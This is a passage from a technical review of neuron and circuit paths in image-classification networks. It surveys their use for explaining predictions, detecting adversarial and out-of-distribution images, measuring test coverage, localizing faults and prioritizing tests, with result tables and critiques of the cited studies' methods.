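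For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock. Starting from the top 10% of channels would give more circuits, so the number isn't a count of the concepts in the image. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several circuits. The second check admits only channels with similar top images, so a circuit's pictures will look coherent partly because the method requires it.

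Their ablation test includes a random control, which the early studies of critical paths lack. They removed the circuits' channels, the same number of random channels, or the same number of channels from outside the circuits, then recorded the average class score before softmax on 100 ImageNet images.

| Network | Nothing removed | Random channels | Circuits | Outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
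| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain channels that matter, though much less so in MobileNetV3, a small network for mobile devices. In a separate test of whether each circuit matches a concept, 33 people rated the circuits' relevance to the image at 3.65 out of 5 and the diversity of the concepts at 4.0. These ratings measure whether the pictures make sense to people, and a circuit could score well without having much influence on the prediction.

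Kwon and colleagues come closer to connecting the two with a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet-50 labelled as a soccer ball. They either set each circuit in the network's last block to zero or doubled it. The score for "schipperke" rose most when they switched off a circuit with pictures typical of soccer balls or, among the doubled circuits, when they doubled one related to schipperkes. The panda case lacks this kind of intervention, although a higher score for the right class doesn't mean that the network's answer changed.

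Because the search starts from active channels rather than a predicted class, it can also find what images of different classes have in common. Daisies and peacocks share a circuit for patterns that radiate from a centre. Tanks, minibuses and moving vans share one for wheels, so the explanations for these predictions partly overlap.

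## Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution images

Detection is easier to score than explanation because researchers alter some of the images themselves, so they know which ones a detector should flag. It is hard to check whether a path explains a prediction correctly, since nobody knows the right explanation in advance.

An adversarial image has nearly the same pixel values as its original, so early layers should respond to both in nearly the same way. The last layers have to respond differently because they produce a different answer. The adversarial image should therefore start on the critical path of its true class and end on the path of the wrong one. Normal images should rarely have such a mixed path, so checking for one could help detect the attack.

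Wang and colleagues' altered image of a tabby cat fits this reasoning, since its gate values came to resemble those of real car wheels in the deeper layers. They found the same trend when they only pushed the network away from the true label and it predicted "borzoi", a breed of dog. But the trend almost disappeared for "tiger cat", because the paths of tabby and tiger cats overlap so much.

These are single examples, and the wider evidence is mixed. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the active parts of fully connected networks trained on small images of digits and clothing. Attacks increased the overlap between classes, as expected, but less in networks trained with adversarial images. However, Lyu and colleagues found that, by their distance measure, adversarial images moved away from the wrong class.

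### A classifier trained on gate values

The tiger cat example suggests that the detector has a serious weakness against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class. Wang and colleagues note that these attacks usually end in a class similar to the true one, and similar classes have the paths that are hardest to tell apart. They therefore tested their detector only on targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong class in advance.

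The experiment used one, five or ten training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, along with an adversarial version of each image. Standard classifiers were trained on VGG-16's gate values to distinguish the original images from the adversarial ones. The test set had one new image per class and its adversarial version. The table gives the AUC, averaged over five runs.

| Classifier | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images |
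|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.904 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 |

All of these are higher than the 0.847 of an earlier detector that looked for inconsistent features. Training on ten times as many images raised the AUC by at most 0.025, so the difference between the two kinds of gate values is fairly easy to learn.

The test was also fairly easy. Wang and colleagues assigned the target classes at random, and a random class out of 1,000 is seldom similar to the true one. The attack could also alter images a lot. It took ten steps of 0.01 per pixel, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel could change by up to 0.1, over six times the limit of 4/255 that Reznik and colleagues used.

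When Qiu and colleagues plotted AlexNet's gate values in two dimensions, normal images and images from untargeted attacks almost coincided. The AUC of about 0.9 for learned gates therefore applies to targeted attacks, and probably not to untargeted ones, which make smaller changes.

### Comparing an image with its class path

Qiu and colleagues reduce each path to a few similarities before training a detector. Their image-to-class similarity is the share of synapses on an image's path that also lie on the class path of its predicted class. On LeNet, nearly all normal test images scored 1, although none had been used to build the class paths. Most adversarial images scored lower.

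In larger networks, Qiu and colleagues compute the similarity separately for each layer. They also trace a second path from the class with the second-highest score and compare it with that class's own path. In an adversarial image, the runner-up is often the true class, so this second similarity tends to be higher than in a normal image. The detector combines the two sets of similarities into one score:

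Σ wₗsₗ − Σ vₗtₗ, summed over the layers l.

Here s is the similarity for the predicted class, t is the similarity for the runner-up, and the weights w and v can't be negative. A low score suggests that the image is adversarial or out-of-distribution. For example, with two layers and all weights equal to 1, a normal image with s values of 0.95 and 0.90 and t values of 0.70 and 0.60 scores 0.55. An adversarial image with s values of 0.85 and 0.75 and t values of 0.85 and 0.80 scores −0.05.

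Qiu and colleagues fitted the weights on 10% of their images and tested the detector on the other 90%. On ImageNet, they attacked only one test image per class to save computing time. Two of the attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method (BIM), limit the change to each pixel. BIM repeats FGSM in smaller steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack keep the overall change small, while JSMA changes as few pixels as possible. The table gives the AUC for the untargeted versions.

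| Attack | LeNet | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BIM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| JSMA | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The AUC on AlexNet rises from 0.86 to 0.94 for the targeted version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Qiu and colleagues explain that reaching a particular class takes a larger change, which is easier to detect. This supports the view that Wang and colleagues tested the easier case. The detector also works on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers that fool a network wherever they appear. The AUC was 0.80 for the smallest patches and 0.90 for patches half as large as the image.

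The runner-up class may help detect adversarial images even without a path. If an attack makes the smallest change that alters the label, the true class will score just below the wrong one, so a narrow gap between the top two scores is itself suspicious. Qiu and colleagues compare their detector with learned gates but not with this gap, so their results don't show how much of the detection comes from the paths.

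Effective paths are clearly better than learned gates for detecting untargeted attacks. A linear detector on effective paths beat even a random forest on gate values for every attack except patches and random images. The linear detector also has far less to learn, since its input for AlexNet's eight layers is 16 numbers per image instead of 1,152 gate values. About 100 images were enough to train it on AlexNet, and about 400 on ResNet-50.

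The effective-path detector also generalizes better to attacks that are missing from its training set. Qiu and colleagues added attacks to the training set one at a time and tested the detector on all of them at each stage. It performed well even on attacks that had not yet been added. A linear detector on gates improved abruptly on targeted attacks once the training set contained them, which suggests that it had been learning features specific to particular attacks.

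Changing θ, the share of a neuron's value that the kept inputs must supply, affects detection mainly when θ is low. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on AlexNet, the AUC is 0.77 at θ = 0.1, 0.84 at 0.3 and 0.86 at 0.5. Between θ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the AUC changes by no more than 0.01.

### Why the last layers are enough

Three layers are enough to detect attacks on AlexNet, and ten of the 50 layers are enough on ResNet-50. Adding the rest of the path barely improves detection.

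If an adversarial image starts on its true class's path, as the original reasoning assumes, it should be least similar to the wrong class's path in the early layers. Qiu and colleagues' results don't fit this prediction well. They found the largest gap between normal and adversarial images where AlexNet's convolutional layers meet its fully connected ones, and in the last few layers of ResNet-50.

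This may be because the first layers have dense class paths that probably overlap a great deal between classes, so an image's path will mostly fall inside the class path whatever the image shows. Another possible reason is that the trace starts at the wrong class and follows only inputs that support it, so it can miss early activity that belongs to the true class. The detector seems to find unusual support for the label in the layers near the output.

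Detection may not require selecting units. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) describes a detector for ResNet-20 that compares an image's features in each layer with the average features of each class. Normal images become steadily more similar to their class average with depth, while adversarial images depart from this pattern. A single threshold detects 80.28% of the adversarial images. That rate is hard to compare with an AUC because it also depends on how many normal images the threshold flags.

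### Ptolemy's accuracy

In Ptolemy, Gan and colleagues use the same kind of similarity but count neurons instead of synapses, then pass the result to a random forest of 100 decision trees. On AlexNet, Ptolemy's average AUC over five attacks is 0.86 at θ = 0.1, 0.94 at θ = 0.5 and 0.91 at θ = 0.9. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.9 to class paths growing until they overlap too much. Qiu and colleagues saw no such drop, perhaps because they tested the effect of θ on only one attack.

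Ptolemy improves on the effective path mostly in speed. Its backward variants beat the effective path by at most 0.02 on AlexNet, and on ResNet-50 the two score 0.900 and 0.898. The lead over learned gates is larger, up to 0.10 on AlexNet and 0.14 to 0.16 on ResNet-18.

For the Carlini–Wagner attack on AlexNet, Gan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 for the effective path, while Qiu and colleagues' linear detector scored 0.86. The final classifier may account for much of the difference, since Qiu and colleagues also got their best results from a random forest. Small differences between published figures mean little, because this gap of 0.08 between two tests of the same kind of path is four times Ptolemy's largest lead over the effective path.

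Gan and colleagues also report that Ptolemy can detect adversarial images made by attackers who know how the detector works, though less accurately than ordinary adversarial images.

### False alarms

Zhang and colleagues provide a test that shows how a detector behaves at a particular threshold, which an AUC doesn't. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 normal CIFAR-10 images to predict the network's label from an image's path through ResNet-10. If the tree's prediction for a new image differs from the network's label, the detector flags the image. Training the tree requires no adversarial images, which is an advantage because attackers can always invent new attacks.

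Zhang and colleagues ran 17 attacks on 500 images and tested effective paths, their own slices and the raw feature maps as inputs to the tree. Recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. The test set contained one normal image for each successful attack, so the approximate share of normal images that each detector flags can be calculated from its recall and precision.

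| Input to the tree | Recall | Precision | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature maps | 62% | 63% | about 36% |
| Effective paths | 100% | 67% | about 49% |
| Slices | 100% | 83% | about 20% |

The effective-path version catches every attack but also flags about half of all normal images. Even the slice-based version would be impractical on ordinary traffic. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, it would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught.

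The perfect recall is also puzzling. Both extraction methods start at the predicted class, so the synapses in the final layer identify that class with certainty. A tree that used them would always agree with the network and never flag anything. Perhaps the tree's input left out the final layer, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so. Their result supports using slices rather than effective paths in this kind of detector, but it is weaker evidence for doing so in a detector that uses similarities.

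### What a class subnetwork adds

A good way to measure what paths contribute is to add them to a detector that works without them, as Wang and colleagues did in 2019 with the subnetworks they had learned for each class. The original detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, relative to how much those features normally vary. A deviation of 0.3 is large for a feature that usually varies by 0.1 but small for one that usually varies by 1. Their version computes the features with a class's subnetwork instead of the full network.

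They tested both versions on FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. In one setting, they trained and tested the detector on the same attack. In the other, they trained it only on FGSM and tested it on the other three. The table gives the average AUC.

| Images | Known attacks: full network | Known attacks: subnetworks | Unseen attacks: full network | Unseen attacks: subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
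| CIFAR-10 | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.930 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.887 |
| House numbers | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.848 | 0.887 |

For known attacks, the subnetworks raise the average AUC by only about 0.004. For unseen attacks, they raise it on two datasets and lower it on the third. Individual results vary more. When DeepFool is the unseen attack, the subnetworks raise the AUC by 0.066 on house numbers and lower it by 0.042 on CIFAR-100.

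Most of the detection performance here clearly comes from the full network's features. The subnetworks do seem to help against the Carlini–Wagner attack, raising the AUC in all six comparisons, by 0.010 to 0.044. It is uncertain whether they help because they are class-specific. Subnetworks of the same size with randomly chosen channels would have been a useful control.

### Chains evolved to expose anomalies

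Zhao and colleagues search for chains of neurons that expose anomalies well. They build a chain for a class as follows:

1. Pick one neuron at random in each layer.
2. Run the class's training images through the network and record the values at these neurons. In a network with five layers, each image gives five numbers.
3. Fit a one-class model, which learns what normal values look like from normal images alone.
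4. Use the model to score a mixture of normal images and anomalies. Set a threshold that 95% of the normal images pass, and count the share of anomalies that fail.
5. Replace the neuron in one random layer and repeat steps 2 to 4. Keep the change if the model now catches more anomalies.
6. Stop after 5,000 mutations.

The one-class model finds the smallest sphere that contains most of the normal points. For points xᵢ, it chooses a centre a and a radius R that minimise

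R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, with ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here n is the number of points, and ξᵢ measures how far point i may lie outside the sphere. The setting ν controls how heavily such exceptions are penalized. A small ν gives a heavy penalty and so a larger sphere. The method first transforms the data, so the boundary can have a more complicated shape in the original space.

Zhao and colleagues keep 21 chains for each class. Given a new image, the network predicts a class, and that class's 21 models each score the image. If all 21 accept it, the final score is the highest of their scores. If all 21 reject it, the final score is the lowest. If they disagree, the majority decides, and the final score is the median of the majority's scores. Going from one chain to three gives most of the benefit of voting.

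The tests covered five networks: LeNet trained on handwritten digits, and a VGG-16 and a ResNet trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers. The attacks were FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and PGD, which is closely related to BIM. The detection AUC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1 across the 25 combinations of network and attack.

By their count, the method came first in 11 of the 25 comparisons with detectors that don't use paths, and second in another eight. Its main rival on some networks was feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it. On the house-number ResNet, feature squeezing scored 0.98 to 1.00 against JSMA, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, while the evolved chains scored 0.91 to 0.93. But on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing never exceeded 0.72.

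These results probably make the evolved chains look better than they are. Zhao and colleagues chose the chains using the mixture in step 4, which contained normal images from a test set and adversarial images from the same five attacks that the detector was later tested on. They don't say whether the final evaluation excluded these images. With 5,000 attempts per chain, the search could easily pick neurons that happen to work well on those images.

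The chains detect attacks better when they are chosen using images from those attacks. In one of the paper's own experiments, choosing them with FGSM images alone lowered the AUC for all 20 combinations with other attacks, by 0.047 on average. For Carlini–Wagner on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it fell from 0.976 to 0.849. The chains still worked on unseen attacks, but no longer outstandingly well.

The search may also be slower than it appears. Zhao and colleagues report that 5,000 mutations took 1.6 hours on LeNet, compared with 5.7 hours to extract effective paths for the whole training set. If the 1.6 hours covers one chain for one class, the 210 chains for ten digits would take two weeks, unless some ran in parallel.

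### Path membership against activation values

Zhao and colleagues' re-test of older paths is the most informative part of their study. They first ran the effective-path detector in its usual form, which measures how much of an image's path lies inside its class path. They then drew 21 random chains from the same class paths and applied their own one-class models to the activation values at the chains' neurons. They did the same with chains from Xie and colleagues' relevance paths. None of these chains went through the search for good detectors, so the comparison avoids the selection problem.

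The first two columns of results below compare path membership with activation values on the same class paths. Each number is the average AUC over the five networks.

| Attack | Membership, effective paths | Values, effective paths | Values, relevance paths | Values, evolved chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.862 | 0.984 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| PGD | 0.847 | 0.943 | 0.934 | 0.983 |
| JSMA | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
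| DeepFool | 0.909 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.958 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.969 |

The two methods differ most on FGSM attacks against the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Detection based on path membership has an AUC of 0.73, while detection based on activation values at neurons drawn from the same paths has an AUC of 0.998. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, the first method detects 8% of the attacks and the second detects nearly all of them.

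Such a large difference is possible because membership in the effective path does not show how large the values are. Suppose an attack doubles every input to a neuron whose bias is zero. The neuron's value doubles, and so does the target that the kept inputs have to reach. The path therefore keeps the same inputs, although every value is far from normal. FGSM and PGD may cause changes of this kind because they alter pixels all over the image.

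Membership is often the better signal against the other attacks, which change few pixels or keep the overall change small. It performs better in ten of these 15 comparisons, and in 11 of all 25. On the house-number ResNet, it detects JSMA with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for values at the same paths' neurons and 0.93 for the evolved chains. Knowing which inputs supported the answer seems to help when the values stay close to normal.

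The re-test may understate the effective path's performance. For this method, Zhao and colleagues link to the code for DeepDataProfiler, a separate public tool, and they don't say whether their version used the runner-up class. Qiu and colleagues' full detector scored 0.88 for FGSM on ResNet-50, though on different images.

The success of activation values doesn't show that path neurons are special, either. Chains from the effective paths and from the relevance paths perform almost identically, with average AUCs less than 0.01 apart for every attack. Perhaps nearly any set of neurons would do about as well. Zhao and colleagues found that their evolved chains were clearly better at detecting attacks than the random chains the search started from, but they didn't compare neurons from a class path with neurons from the rest of the network.

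Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, use both kinds of information. They describe each neuron by its output and its influence on the decision, then check how well normal images cover the resulting state. They report that this beats 21 earlier methods at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The method still uses each neuron's contribution but doesn't reduce it to a yes or no.

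### Out-of-distribution images

An out-of-distribution image comes from a different source than the training images, such as a picture of a shirt given to a network trained only on digits. The network can misclassify such an image even if nobody has tampered with it, because the network assigns every image to one of its classes.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a network and a set of unfamiliar images. For digits, the unfamiliar images were clothing and handwritten characters from many alphabets. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they came from three collections of photographs, and each of these two datasets also served as unfamiliar images for the other. The table gives the average AUC for each network. The last column shows results for an earlier detector by Zhao and colleagues, which uses two whole layers instead of paths.

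| Network | Membership, effective paths | Values, effective paths | Values, evolved chains | Two whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.858 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| VGG-16, house numbers | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| ResNet, house numbers | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.989 |

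Here membership does worse than activation values in all 18 cases, so its advantage against subtle attacks doesn't extend to these cases. The evolved chains do best, but the average for the detector without paths is never more than 0.01 worse.

The choice of chains is less of a concern here than for attacks. Zhao and colleagues selected the chains using only one collection of unfamiliar images per dataset, and the chains worked nearly as well on most of the other collections. The exception was house numbers shown to the two CIFAR-10 networks, where the AUC fell to 0.98. Chains selected with adversarial images also detected unfamiliar images about equally well in most cases, so selecting chains doesn't require examples of every kind of anomaly.

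Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, group the activations in each chosen layer into a few clusters and define an image's path as the sequence of clusters its activations fall into. They treat a rare path, rather than a poor match with one class, as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

In one of their experiments, they trained a small network on pictures of cats and dogs, adding a red patch to most cats and a blue patch to most dogs. The network learned the colours instead of the animals. When they built the paths from 10,000 images, nearly all images with a blue patch followed one sequence and nearly all with a red patch followed another. A third sequence contained 847 images with patches of random colours, about half of them cats. It matched the red-patch sequence in the first three of the four layers and differed only in the last. As with the effective path, the evidence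 that something was wrong appeared close to the output.

Images with no recognisable content are the hardest test of path membership. Qiu and colleagues report that their detector catches 94% of random images on LeNet and reaches an AUC of 0.91 on AlexNet. When Zhao and colleagues re-tested path membership, it also detected random noise fairly well, with an AUC of at least 0.89 in nine of ten cases.

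Image-to-class similarity failed to detect fooling images, which look meaningless but which an algorithm has evolved until the network assigns them to a class with high confidence. The AUC was 0.54 on LeNet and between 0.42 and 0.49 on the other four networks, slightly worse than guessing. Activation values at neurons from the same paths gave AUCs of at least 0.996. Zhao and colleagues explain that when the network is as confident about an anomaly as about a normal image, their paths are similar. A high image-to-class similarity therefore shows that the network reached a label through its usual path for that class, even when the image contains nothing a person would recognise.

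## Detecting misclassified images and gaps in a test set

An ordinary misclassified image may be as hard to detect from its path as a fooling image. The photograph is unaltered, so its path needn't switch between classes partway through the network, as an adversarial image's should. If the network classifies a dog with pointed ears as a cat, the image's path may resemble a cat's from the first layer to the last.

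Xie and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a mistake. In unknown logic, the image's path resembles none of the paths the network learned in training. In incorrect logic, it resembles the path of the wrong class, as when a dog's path resembles a cat's. Comparing an image's path with the class path of its predicted class could reveal the first kind of mistake but not the second, because the path would look normal for that class.

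Networks also tend to confuse similar classes, whose paths can be the hardest to tell apart, as they were for tabby and tiger cats. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports that a ten-class network labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs, while the next most common confusion, cats labelled as birds, occurred 28 times. Zhao and colleagues don't include ordinary mistakes among the anomalies that their evolved chains are meant to detect.

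### Neuron Path Coverage

Xie and colleagues use paths for a related task, which is to judge how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network. In ordinary software, a tester measures the share of the code that the tests have run, because bugs may remain in the rest. Neuron Path Coverage applies this idea to the abstract paths that Xie and colleagues build from clusters of training images. It gives one score to a whole test set and doesn't require the true labels. The structural version works as follows:

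1. Run a test image through the network, note the predicted class and extract the image's path by relevance propagation.
2. Compare this path with every abstract path of the predicted class, one layer at a time, by Jaccard overlap.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bins for each layer of each abstract path, and mark the bin that contains the overlap.
4. Repeat this for all the test images, then divide the number of marked bins by the total number.

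With n classes, k abstract paths per class, L layers per path and m bins per layer, the total is n × k × L × m bins. The experiments used m = 200.

The activation version replaces the overlap with a distance. For each abstract path, it finds the training image in that path's cluster whose own path is most similar to the test image's. It then measures the distance between the two images' activation values at the neurons on the abstract path, and divides distances from 0 to 2 into bins.

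Suppose the class "dog" has two abstract paths, one for side views and one for faces. In one layer, the side-view path contains neurons 1 to 4 and the face path contains neurons 4 to 7. The network labels three test images "dog". The distances in this example are invented.

| Image | Neurons on its path | Overlap, side view | Overlap, face | Distance, side view | Distance, face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
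| A | 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| C | 4, 8, 9 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Each path has five bins, which makes ten in total. In the structural version, A marks two bins, B adds none and C adds one, so the coverage is 30%. In the activation version, A marks two, B adds one and C adds two, so the coverage is 50%. B uses as many side-view neurons as A, but their values are less typical, and only the activation version measures that difference.

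C fills a gap because its path is unlike either abstract path, but it might still be a correctly labelled dog in an odd pose. Conversely, a cat that the network labels "dog" through neurons 2, 3 and 4 would add nothing to the structural coverage. The measure is therefore better suited to finding unfamiliar images than wrong labels.

The size of the test set also limits the score. Each image marks at most one bin per layer of each abstract path in its class, so with n classes and m bins per layer, N images can cover at most N/(n × m) of the bins. For example, with ten classes and 200 bins per layer, 1,000 images can cover at most 50% of them. Comparing two test sets therefore makes sense only if they are the same size.

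### Test sets with more mistakes

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 correctly classified images and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with images the network had misclassified. They repeated this five times for each of their five networks. In most cases, both versions of path coverage rose with the number of misclassified images, and more steadily than the earlier measures did.

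This result is weaker than it sounds. Plain neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test set pushes above a threshold, also rose with the number of natural mistakes when that threshold was 0.5. Xie and colleagues also divide every change by that measure's own range, so the comparison doesn't show how much each measure rose. A rise from 30.0% to 30.2% can produce the same curve as a rise from 30% to 50%.

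Xie and colleagues don't include a control with unusual images that the network classifies correctly. Replacing 100 typical photographs with 100 such images might raise coverage as much as replacing them with misclassified ones. The digit network also misclassifies only about 90 of its 10,000 test images, which is too few to fill the 10% set without repeats.

Path coverage had a clearer advantage when the added images were adversarial. A finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of values into bins, fell on three of the five networks as the share of adversarial images grew. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) warns that a measure's sensitivity to adversarial images doesn't show that it can find faults using natural ones.

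### The case against neuron coverage

Path coverage was partly a response to *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They generated 2,095 test sets using two adversarial attacks, each with an added term that raises neuron coverage by spreading activation more evenly across neurons. They then checked whether test sets with higher coverage were better in three respects, calculating up to 64 correlations for each respect across eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

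| Desired property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| More attacks succeed | 2 | 33 |
| Images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Predictions are balanced across classes | 3 | 21 |

A correlation of at least 0.7 counts as strong here. Some of the negative correlations probably come from how Harel-Canada and colleagues generated the images, because the added term competes with the attack, whose average success rate was 65% without the term and 35% at its greatest weight. Even so, the results are good evidence that raising neuron coverage is a poor way to find defects.

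Xie and colleagues answer this only in part, because their experiment measures a different quantity, the share of mistakes in a test set of fixed size. Neuron coverage also did fairly well on natural mistakes. They come closest to a direct answer in their test of how balanced the predictions are, for which they generated the test sets with Harel-Canada and colleagues' own tool. Balance is measured as the entropy of the predicted classes divided by its maximum. It is 1 if each class receives an equal share of the predictions, 0 if one class receives them all, and 0.30 if two of ten classes receive half each.

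The table shows the correlation between path coverage and balance for test sets of 100 and 500 images.

| Network and images | Structural, 100 | Activation, 100 | Structural, 500 | Activation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 0.72 | −0.24 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
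| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The structural version averages 0.61 for the smaller sets and 0.87 for the larger ones. The averages for plain neuron coverage all lie between −0.10 and 0.07. The activation version is less convincing. Xie and colleagues report averages of 0.60 and 0.89 for it, but their figures for the four networks average only 0.30 and 0.49.

The structural version's high correlations result partly from the definition of path coverage, which has separate bins for each predicted class. If a network labels all 500 images "dog", they can fill only the bins for dogs, so coverage can't exceed 10%. If the predictions are spread evenly over ten classes, the limit is 25%. With 100 images, the limit is 5% in both cases, which may be why the correlation is less consistent for the smaller sets. A tester could check the balance by counting the predictions for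 each class, without extracting any paths.

### Locating suspicious neurons

Software engineers often locate a bug by looking for statements that run in many failing tests but few passing ones. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, apply this to neurons on critical paths. They extract each test image's path by relevance and count how often each neuron on it is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. One of their three suspiciousness scores, called Tarantula, is

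f / (f + p),

where f is the share of failures in which the neuron is active and p is the share of successes. A neuron that is active in 40 of 50 failures and 200 of 1,000 successes scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The most suspicious neurons in each layer together form the suspicious path.

To test these paths, Hashemifar and colleagues used gradient ascent to alter correctly classified images so that they activated the suspicious neurons, layer by layer. They compared the results with DeepFault, an earlier method that scores neurons without extracting paths. When both methods used Tarantula and 50 suspicious neurons per layer, the average accuracy of three small CIFAR-10 networks fell from 100% to 29% with the path method and to 64% with DeepFault.

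The path method may do more damage simply because it changes the images more. On digits, with ten suspicious neurons per layer, it changed the images twice as much as DeepFault did on average, measured by Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10, its images scored worse on a standard measure of how natural they look. Hashemifar and colleagues also don't compare the suspicious neurons with random ones.

The headline result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with its best score. This rate is the share of misclassified generated images that activate the suspicious path, averaged over networks and settings, not the share of faults that the method found. The procedure generates images to activate that path, so a high rate is unsurprising. The share among all generated images, including those that the network still classified correctly, averages 96.9%, so activating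 the path doesn't distinguish misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

The experiment shows that forcing the suspicious neurons to activate can cause new mistakes, but not that these neurons caused the original ones. A better test would be to adjust their weights and see whether the network stops making the original mistakes.

### Generating test images

Paths can also guide the search for new test images. *DeepCNP* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) builds the network's decision paths from how neurons respond to the training data, then alters a starting image so that its path aligns with a different one. The target path also specifies the label that the altered image should receive, and the method picks starting images that are easy to align. Guiding the changes this way avoids many of the useless images that random changes produce.

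They report that DeepCNP finds more defects than earlier methods and generates test images of more classes. This makes sense, since targeting each path in turn should produce more variety than repeating the easiest attack. However, the images are altered, as in adversarial attacks, so the number of defects found doesn't show how well paths would identify mistakes on ordinary photographs.

### The network's own confidence

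The simplest way to look for mistakes is to rank images by their highest softmax probability and check the least confident predictions first. This takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed the probabilities. By contrast, Xie and colleagues needed about 120 seconds to compute structural path coverage for 1,000 ImageNet images on VGG-16, not counting the time to prepare the training paths.

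*DeepGini* (2019) scores each image using all of its predicted class probabilities. The score, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is 0 for a certain prediction and 0.5 for an even split between two classes. Ranking images by this score found mistakes earlier than rankings based on neuron coverage. Weiss (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, confirmed this with 32,200 trained models and found that using only the highest softmax probability works equally well. Path coverage would therefore have to outperform this very simple method.

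*Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) compares its selection method with others, including path coverage and DeepGini. Its method ranks images by how much neurons' values change when the image changes slightly. When this method selected 5% of the digit images, a small network misclassified 81.8% of the selected images, a higher rate than with any of the other methods. But the researchers had shifted, rotated, blurred or otherwise altered the test images. The comparison also puts path coverage at a disadvantage, because path coverage selects images that fill different bins rather than those most likely to be misclassified.

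No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to compare a path signal with softmax confidence for finding mistakes on unaltered images. Recent results for other signals suggest that confidence would be hard to improve on. In *ShiftGuard*, the distance between an image's internal features and those of known images was worse than confidence at ranking mistakes, and combining the two was also worse than confidence alone.

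*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar result for scores that measure how stable a prediction is under small changes to the image. Across 48 runs with convolutional networks, confidence had an average AUC of 0.876, and the main stability score was worse in all 16 configurations. Stability mostly measured the same thing as confidence. However, averaging the confidence over several altered copies of an image raised the AUC from 0.920 to 0.939 in one set of networks.

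Confidence is an imperfect guide to mistakes because a network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, as *RAT* (2025) points out. In *ShiftGuard*, the network's confidence averaged 98.1% on a set of images where its accuracy was 92.4%. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving up to 30 versions of a network during training and measuring how much their predictions for an image differ from the final network's. It adds this measure to a score based on the gap between the final network's top two probabilities. The combination improved a measure of how early mistakes appear in the ranking by 1.5% to 16.6% over competing methods.

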